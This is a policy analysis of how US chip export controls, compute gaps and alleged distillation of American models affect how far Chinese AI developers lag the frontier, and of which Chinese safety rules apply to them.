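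How chips are divided among companies also affects how many developers stay near the frontier. If Beijing gave most of the best chips to two or three companies, those companies could train larger models and run many more experiments, while several others would probably fall behind. China would then have fewer near-frontier developers, but its best ones might be closer to the American leaders.

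## Export controls and their effect on the gap

China's shortage of AI chips results largely from American law. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, loosening the rules at times but mostly tightening them. Each version of the rules left some legal way to get computing power, and companies relied on it until BIS closed it.

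### From the H800 to the H20, 2022 to 2025

The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted a chip only if it both computed and exchanged data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia's H800 stayed within the limits because its links to other chips were slower, but it kept nearly all of the H100's computing speed.

A year later, BIS closed this route with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped link speed as a criterion and judged chips mainly by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* that BIS also kept the 2022 licence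 requirements for all of China.

Nvidia responded to the export controls with the H20, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of only about 2,400 but fast memory. In 2024, about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China, most of them H800s and H20s, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips. These figures come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

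Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. BIS restated this in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Quartz (2026) linked the guidance to questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. Chinese companies rented chips from foreign owners because the licence requirement applied to buying chips but not to renting them.

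In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers with different access to chips, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule, two days before it was due to take effect. The same day, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

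In April 2025, the Commerce Department began requiring an export licence for Nvidia's H20 chip and froze Chinese companies' orders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion. In July, Nvidia announced that it would get the licences, but legal imports never returned to their earlier level.

### The H200, which both governments held back

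In December 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Under it, the bureau began to judge each licence application individually, where it had previously presumed it would refuse. Exporters had to certify that there was enough supply for American customers, have the chips tested in the United States, and check who would use them, including remote users, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

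Few H200s arrived, partly because Beijing did not want them. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 from Hong Kong. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so this shipment alone would have added about a sixth to the computing power inside China. By 19 November Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it held some licences.

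### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS filed its rule on renting chips on 16 November 2026. According to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers later also needs one. BIS will review applications case by case.

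Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s or 300 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would take almost two and a half years to pretrain a model like Kimi K3. The rule therefore blocks large training runs but seems to allow small ones. Data centres networked to work as one count together, but a Chinese developer could apparently still rent several unconnected clusters to run experiments or serve customers.

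Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest, so enforcing the rule may require checking what its rented chips are used for.

Three further provisions deal with other routes:

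- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a company with headquarters in the United States. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls.
- Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips. Designers in countries that face licence requirements now have fewer ways to show otherwise.
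- BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

Suppliers and banks reacted before the deadline. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. However, export rules don't cover chips that never leave the United States, and Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad.

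### Hearings and bills in Congress

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct raised national-security questions, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. He told the Senate on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that he said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

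Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation and name two bills, the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) and MATCH. RASA would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. Renting a chip over the internet does not move it across a border, so the November rule has to work indirectly, by controlling the delivery and use of chips in data centres. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier data-centre deals contestable, and a statute would be harder to challenge. MATCH is meant to align allied countries' controls on chip-making equipment with American ones.

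### How fewer chips lead to weaker models

A developer with fewer chips has to train a smaller model, train it on less data, or wait longer for the result. It also can't do as much reinforcement learning. When it has to choose between using its chips for research and serving paying customers, it either slows work on its next model or gives up revenue it would have spent on more chips.

The effect on experiments may matter most. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

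(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose two companies have equally good researchers, but one has a tenth of the other's research compute. Its methods would then improve at about 35% (10^(−0.45)) of the other's pace. To keep up without more chips, it would need six to seven times as much research labour. These figures depend on exponents that are rough guesses, but any similar formula implies that hiring alone is an expensive way to make up for missing chips.

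### A formula for the lag

A simple model converts a shortage of computing power into months of delay. It uses *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If better methods let a developer get the same result from half the operations, its effective compute doubles.

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a follower uses the same methods with 1/*r* of the leader's computing power. The follower today is where the leader was *L* years ago:

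1. The leader's effective compute *L* years ago was 1/*g*^*L* of its present level.
2. The follower's is 1/*r* of the leader's present level.
3. The two are equal when *g*^*L* = *r*, so *L* = ln *r* / ln *g*.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Together, these estimates imply that effective computing power grows about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power lags by ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months.

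| Leader's advantage in computing power (*r*) | Lag if *g* = 15 | Lag if *g* = 7.5 (algorithms improve threefold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 months | 6.5 months |
| 10 | 10.2 months | 13.7 months |
| 16 | 12.3 months | 16.5 months |
| 36 | 15.9 months | 21.3 months |

Each halving of the follower's computing power adds about three months to the gap when *g* is 15. On the figures above, better algorithms account for about two thirds of the leader's growth in effective compute, and the formula assumes the follower gets them too. Kaplan agrees that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

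The formula predicts too long a lag if *r* is the ratio of the two countries' total training compute. The United States has about 16 times as much as China, which implies a lag of a year, but the best Chinese models were only four to six months behind in the summer of 2026. The ratio of compute between individual training runs fits better. Training Kimi K3 took at least a quarter as many operations as training most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so *r* is at most about four and the lag at most about six months. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the training compute of Anthropic's models have typically been too high, which may be why outsiders expected a larger gap.

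### Where the formula fails

The assumption of identical methods is the most doubtful. Greenblatt's formula implies that a Chinese developer with a tenth of the leader's research compute would fall about five months further behind every year if it had to discover everything itself. The Chinese lag did not grow that fast between 2023 and mid-2026, so Chinese developers have probably taken many of their methods from published research, former employees of other companies and American models.

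Even a method that everyone knows may help the leader more than its followers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In one invented example, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. If a method quadrupled the leader's efficiency but only doubled that of a follower with a tenth of the computing power, *r* would effectively be 20 and the lag would be 13 months.

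The formula also assumes that *g* is constant. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before. The change came in April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models. If such a speed-up reaches every developer, it shortens the lag in months without any change in *r*.

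### When only the leader speeds up

In November 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and their risks, reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

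Suppose a follower is eight points behind the leader on such an index, and both gain 14 points a year. The leader then doubles its pace to 28, while the follower stays at 14.

| Months since the leader sped up | Gap in points | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
| 6 | 15 | 6.9 months | 12.9 months |
| 12 | 22 | 9.4 months | 18.9 months |

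For almost seven months, the backward-looking lag does not change, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached at its old pace. Meanwhile, the gap in points nearly doubles. After a year the leader is 22 points ahead. The backward-looking lag is then 9.4 months, because the leader gained those points at its new pace, but the follower needs 18.9 months to gain them, as the leader would have at its old pace. A published lag of six months could therefore hide a rapidly growing lead. If the leader sped up by a factor of 1.4, the gap after a year would be about 14 points.

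Whether Chinese developers can speed up too depends partly on what is accelerating AI R&D at Anthropic. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on, saying that it could help other developers speed up.

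Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test their extra ideas, and those purchases would explain part of it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) also treats research compute as essential. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the report. Cotra's simple model gives labour and research compute equal weight, so doubling overall progress with AI labour alone takes perhaps ten times as much effective labour. Anthropic's employees informally report a factor of about 12.

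Both accounts suggest that chips matter more as AI takes over research, because both the AI systems doing the research and their experiments run on chips. Kaplan emphasizes algorithms but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Export controls could therefore slow Chinese developers most just as American developers speed up. This remains a prediction, since nobody has published a comparable study of a Chinese developer.

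### Do the controls hold China back?

Chinese companies say that export controls are holding them back. Martin Lau of Tencent told analysts that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to ABC News. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Companies could use such statements to excuse a late or weak model, but listed companies also have reason not to alarm investors needlessly. Other evidence supports their claims. DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the latest chips, and China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, is running at 98% of capacity.

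The formula gives a rough estimate of the new rule's effect. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres abroad supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. If Chinese developers lost all of that 30%, *r* would rise by a factor of 1.43, which would add about 1.6 months to the lag at *g* = 15. The true effect could be larger, because the rented chips are among the best that Chinese developers have for training, or smaller, because some data centres will get licences. Losing the rented chips would therefore probably not be enough by itself to produce the forecast lag of up to nine months.

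Chinese developers came much closer to the frontier while export controls were getting stricter, which critics can cite as evidence against the controls. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Chinese companies could legally buy H800s and then H20s for most of that period, and could rent better chips abroad until November 2026. It also doesn't show how close they would have come with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips.

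Another objection is that scarcity forced Chinese companies to become efficient. DeepSeek and MiniMax developed forms of attention that need less compute, which supports this, since a company with plenty of chips has less reason to invent them. But both companies published their methods, and an efficiency gain that everyone adopts leaves *r* unchanged. An efficiency gain narrows the gap only if the leaders ignore it or if it helps small clusters more than large ones.

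The controls may also speed up Chinese chip-making. Experts quoted by AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expected them to limit access to chips in the short term and to strengthen Beijing's efforts to develop its own. There is good evidence that the controls created demand for Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 90% before the controls, and an analyst cited by Kok and colleagues put it at 55% in 2025. Huawei's production has grown from a reported 200,000 chips in 2024 to an estimated 1.5 million in 2026. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in mid-2025.

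Some of that progress relied on foreign factories. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that, after the controls began, Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million Ascend 910B processor dies made by TSMC. SMIC lacks the best foreign equipment, and fewer than half of its dies were reportedly usable in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC. Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast as Huawei's main chip of 2026. China had named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, so it would have subsidised chip-making even without the controls, though its chipmakers would probably have had fewer willing customers.

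The two sides are partly talking about different periods. More domestic chips could make China less vulnerable to American rules in the 2030s, but Blablová and Rahman expect the country to stay at least one hardware generation behind for the rest of this decade. In 2027 the controls will probably keep Chinese developers some months further behind than they would be without them. The November rule will take time to have an effect, because existing rental arrangements can continue until February and the next few Chinese models may already be in training.

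The effect of export controls may also fall mainly on start-ups. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects fierce competition for computing power inside China, in which Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have an advantage because they own data centres. Moonshot and MiniMax, which made the two highest-scoring Chinese models of early December, would have to rent from these competitors.

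## Learning from American models

A developer short of chips can also catch up by learning from companies that have more. The most disputed way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Most AI companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict, though it is not illegal in itself.

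### How distillation works

The term once had a narrower meaning. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and in the original method, from 2015, a *student* model learned to reproduce its *teacher's* probabilities. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough of these numbers, so competitors have to train on the text instead, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. This usually takes four steps:

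1. The developer assembles questions and tasks, often about a million.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably with its reasoning written out.
3. The developer throws away the wrong or poor answers.
4. The student learns to predict the remaining answers token by token, which is called *supervised fine-tuning*.

A teacher model can also grade the student model's work or write new tasks for reinforcement learning. Even a small project can produce reusable data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

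Style transfers easily, so easily that some Chinese models say they are Claude. Worked reasoning also transfers well if the student is large enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores of Qwen models that learned from DeepSeek's R1:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
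| DeepSeek R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Copying a teacher works less well for long tasks that the student can't yet do, because the teacher's successful attempts rarely include the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to. The student has to make its own attempts and learn from the results, as in reinforcement learning.

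*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared two ways of training a student model on long tasks. The student could consult a stronger model during training but had to work alone in the test. It succeeded 59.8% of the time after training on its own attempts, with the consultations as a reference, and 55.4% after imitating the consulted responses. With no adviser at all, it succeeded 52.1% of the time. Imitation therefore helped even on long tasks, but less than half as much as training on the student's own attempts.

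### The allegations

In a memo about DeepSeek to a committee of the House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said it had found "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). The memo also accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect the outputs of American models automatically, as The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reported.

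Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, named three companies and counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, according to Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. A September report put the total at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*.

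| Company | When | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | More than 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their figures shouldn't be added together. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Xiaomi, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

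Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and data attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, these data matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Outsiders can't check the underlying records, and Anthropic uses the allegations to argue for export controls. Still, this is fairly specific evidence that the companies collected Claude's outputs, though much weaker evidence for Anthropic's further claim that their progress depends "in significant part" on those outputs.

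On 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development, "not merely a supplement".

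The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is indirect evidence at best. Some details also look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

### The Chinese answers and the dispute over Kimi K3

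American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The regulators defended it as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. An American official familiar with the talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

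The same month, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. China rejected the accusation and said its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026)). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, implying that 15 days was too short to train a frontier model (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

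Xia's timeline omits Fable 5's first release on 9 June. Anthropic switched the model off worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, and the 1 July date probably refers to its return. Even with the June release, Moonshot had only a few days in June and two weeks in July. That is far too little time to pretrain a model on Fable's outputs, but it might be enough to add some late fine-tuning data.

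Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher model for K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation. The security agencies nevertheless repeated the accusation in September. Moonshot could still have learned from older Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

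### How much distillation helps

The alleged volumes are large enough to matter. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an American open model, totalled 20 billion. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would be at most about 4 billion tokens, and Interconnects expects them to have had a negligible effect. But Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1 into another model, so a small number of exchanges could still be useful.

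Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is limited. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Distillation can save far more computing power on narrow tests, so distilled models look better on benchmarks than they are in general use.

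If distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs to a third, and the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the formula for the lag implies that losing distillation would add roughly five months. That would about double the summer's lag of four to six months. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because followers would keep the data they already have and could distill from other models.

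Several specialists expect a smaller effect. Lambert argues that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability. It is most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics, and needs good examples to start from. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a Chinese open-weight model might teach almost as well as Claude. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes frontier outputs as a very good start for training a model to reason, but not the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would set Chinese labs back temporarily, and start-ups the most, because large companies have more data of their own.

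Researchers have also tried to detect distillation in finished models. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, proposes a way to measure how much one model derives from others. Such a method could help show that a company copied, but not how good its model would have been without copying.

### Does Kimi K3's weakness at hacking point to distillation?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general benchmarks. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain little of that help. K3 could then have learned Claude's general programming ability but not its skill at attacking software. The American models in the hacking tests ran with their safeguards off.

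The mechanism is plausible, but GLM-5.2 is evidence against a large effect. Z.ai is also among the accused companies, yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. If blocked answers were the main problem, hacking should have been its weak point, but its largest gap was in rewriting programs, which there is little reason to block. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) had already cited the hacking ability of the earlier GLM-5.1 as an exception to the rule that distilled models are inferior.

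A general weakness at long, difficult tasks would explain K3's results just as well. To separate the two explanations, evaluators could compare K3 with American models on equally hard tasks that no safeguard blocks.

### Papers, open models and people

Methods also spread without anyone querying a competitor's model. Once one laboratory shows that an idea works, others know it is worth pursuing. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. R1 followed o1 within months and used perhaps a tenth of the training compute, although the compute figure for o1 is a guess.

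Copying a method still takes time and chips. A company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need another three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai use more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they can't be getting all their methods ready-made.

Open-weight models let companies skip even more of the work. aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports the view that Chinese developers keep catching up because DeepSeek gives them a strong base model to improve. Access to DeepSeek's base model can't explain the best models of late 2026, since Moonshot and MiniMax pretrain their own, and both have models larger than DeepSeek's.

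American companies also build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. This was legal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using their models in the same way.

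Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Yao Shunyu did in moving from OpenAI to Tencent. But most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. These moves may therefore help American companies more than Chinese ones.

### Would the followers slow down with the leaders?

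How a halt would affect Chinese developers would depend on whether the American companies withdrew their models or only stopped improving them. If the models stayed on sale, Chinese developers could keep learning from stronger models until they had nearly caught up. Their dependence would slow them mainly after that, when they had little left to copy and had to find the next methods themselves. If the companies withdrew the models, the slowdown would begin sooner.

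Suppose a follower is eight points behind the leaders on a capability index and gains 14 points a year. It would reach their present level in about seven months. If half its progress came from learning from the leaders' model outputs, and it lost that half immediately, it would need about 14 months. If the share were only a tenth, it would need less than eight months. These shares are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones.

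Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies can make advances on their own. Moonshot improved K3 substantially through reinforcement learning, and Chinese companies have developed new forms of attention that their competitors copied. Other evidence is ambiguous. American companies were the first to develop reasoning models and strong agents, which could be because Chinese companies depend on American models, but a developer with fewer chips would also tend to develop them later.

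Four kinds of observation would help to tell dependence from independent ability:

- Progress after a loss of access. If American companies block distillation more effectively, dependent developers should slow down more than ByteDance, which says it has decided against the practice. The interruption to Fable in June was a poor test because it was short and older Claude models remained available. The chip rule of November will complicate any new comparison, since it also affects ByteDance.
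- The time taken to match unreleased models. Nobody outside can train on the outputs of a model that its developer keeps to itself. If Chinese companies matched Anthropic's unreleased November model as quickly as they match models on sale, its outputs could not be the reason.
- The order in which abilities appear. A Chinese model that was first in the world at an important kind of long task could not have learned it by copying an American model.
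- A controlled experiment. A developer could train the same base model twice, once with American outputs and once without, using equal computing power and the same reinforcement learning. The difference on private tests would measure the direct benefit, though not the value of knowing from the leaders' example which methods are worth trying.

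## Which safety rules already reach Chinese developers

Chinese developers already face binding AI rules at home, but most of these rules cover the content chatbots show the public. Catastrophic misuse and *loss of control*, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, appear mainly in official guidance and companies' promises.

### Binding rules in China

| Rule | What developers must do | Responsible body | Main concern |
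|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Test public services and register them | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Nothing new for AI | CAC | Security in general |
| Export controls (draft, October 2026) | Register before transferring listed technology abroad | Commerce ministry | National security, misuse, loss of control |
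| AI Safety Governance Framework (2.0 in 2025, 3.0 in 2026) | Nothing, since it is guidance | TC260, a standards committee under the CAC | Content, misuse, loss of control |

The CAC is China's internet regulator. Since August 2023, companies have had to register a generative AI service with it before offering the service to the public in mainland China, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A standard from February 2024 describes the tests a company has to run first:

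1. It puts together at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable.
2. It asks questions from a set of at least 500 that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
3. It asks questions from another set of at least 500 that the model should answer. The model may refuse no more than 5%.

The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, privacy breaches and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that the authorities still focus on information security and political content, not on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

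Registration covers a public service, not the model behind it. A developer could run a dangerous system for months without having to register, as long as it used the model only internally or sold access only abroad. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, said in an interview that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reports to the government, according to a summary in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

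The CAC can order a company to withdraw a service, and few Chinese companies could defy it. But it doesn't use its powers consistently. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, called enforcement "selective and uneven" in a 2025 report quoted in *Local detours on a narrow path*.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new clause on AI, but the clause creates no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. A newer regulation on AI companions adds requirements, including a ban on virtual partners for minors, according to the newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

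The Supreme People's Court has also issued an opinion on liability for AI. According to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026), a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault, but under the official commentary, developers are expected to take more care as systems become more autonomous. The threat of damages gives companies a reason to be careful, but a weak one when a disaster would cost more than they could pay.

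### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposal as part of China's competition with Washington. The commerce ministry also gives a safety reason, to keep AI under human control (the ministry's answers to reporters, 2026).

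The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict technology for finding software flaws. It would also restrict a large model that meets any one of three conditions, as 荣智慧 explains in the magazine 南风窗 (*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 2026):

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is one of the ten most capable models in the world.

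Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 all exceed the size limit. MiniMax's M4, which came out after the draft, does too.

The controls would exempt technology that is already public and foreign customers who use a model through an app or over the internet. Companies that want to publish a new model's weights would get automatic licences, so the controls would not block the easiest way for a dangerous Chinese model to spread.

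Companies must already register before they transfer listed technology abroad. They have to report the parties, the destination, the technology, its use and its price, but they don't have to pass a safety test to register. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and received permission to publish models and license them abroad, according to a state-media account quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

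If the draft becomes law, Beijing could hold back a model's weights simply by ending the automatic licences. Some observers expect Beijing to become stricter. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says China may introduce different rules for open-weight models according to their risk. Lawfare doubts that the government will long tolerate increasingly powerful open models with removable safeguards.

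### Official guidance on loss of control

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers the most serious risks, including loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. TC260 and China's computer emergency response team published version 2.0 in September 2025. That version grades risks from "low" to "extremely serious" by the system's use, intelligence and scale, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

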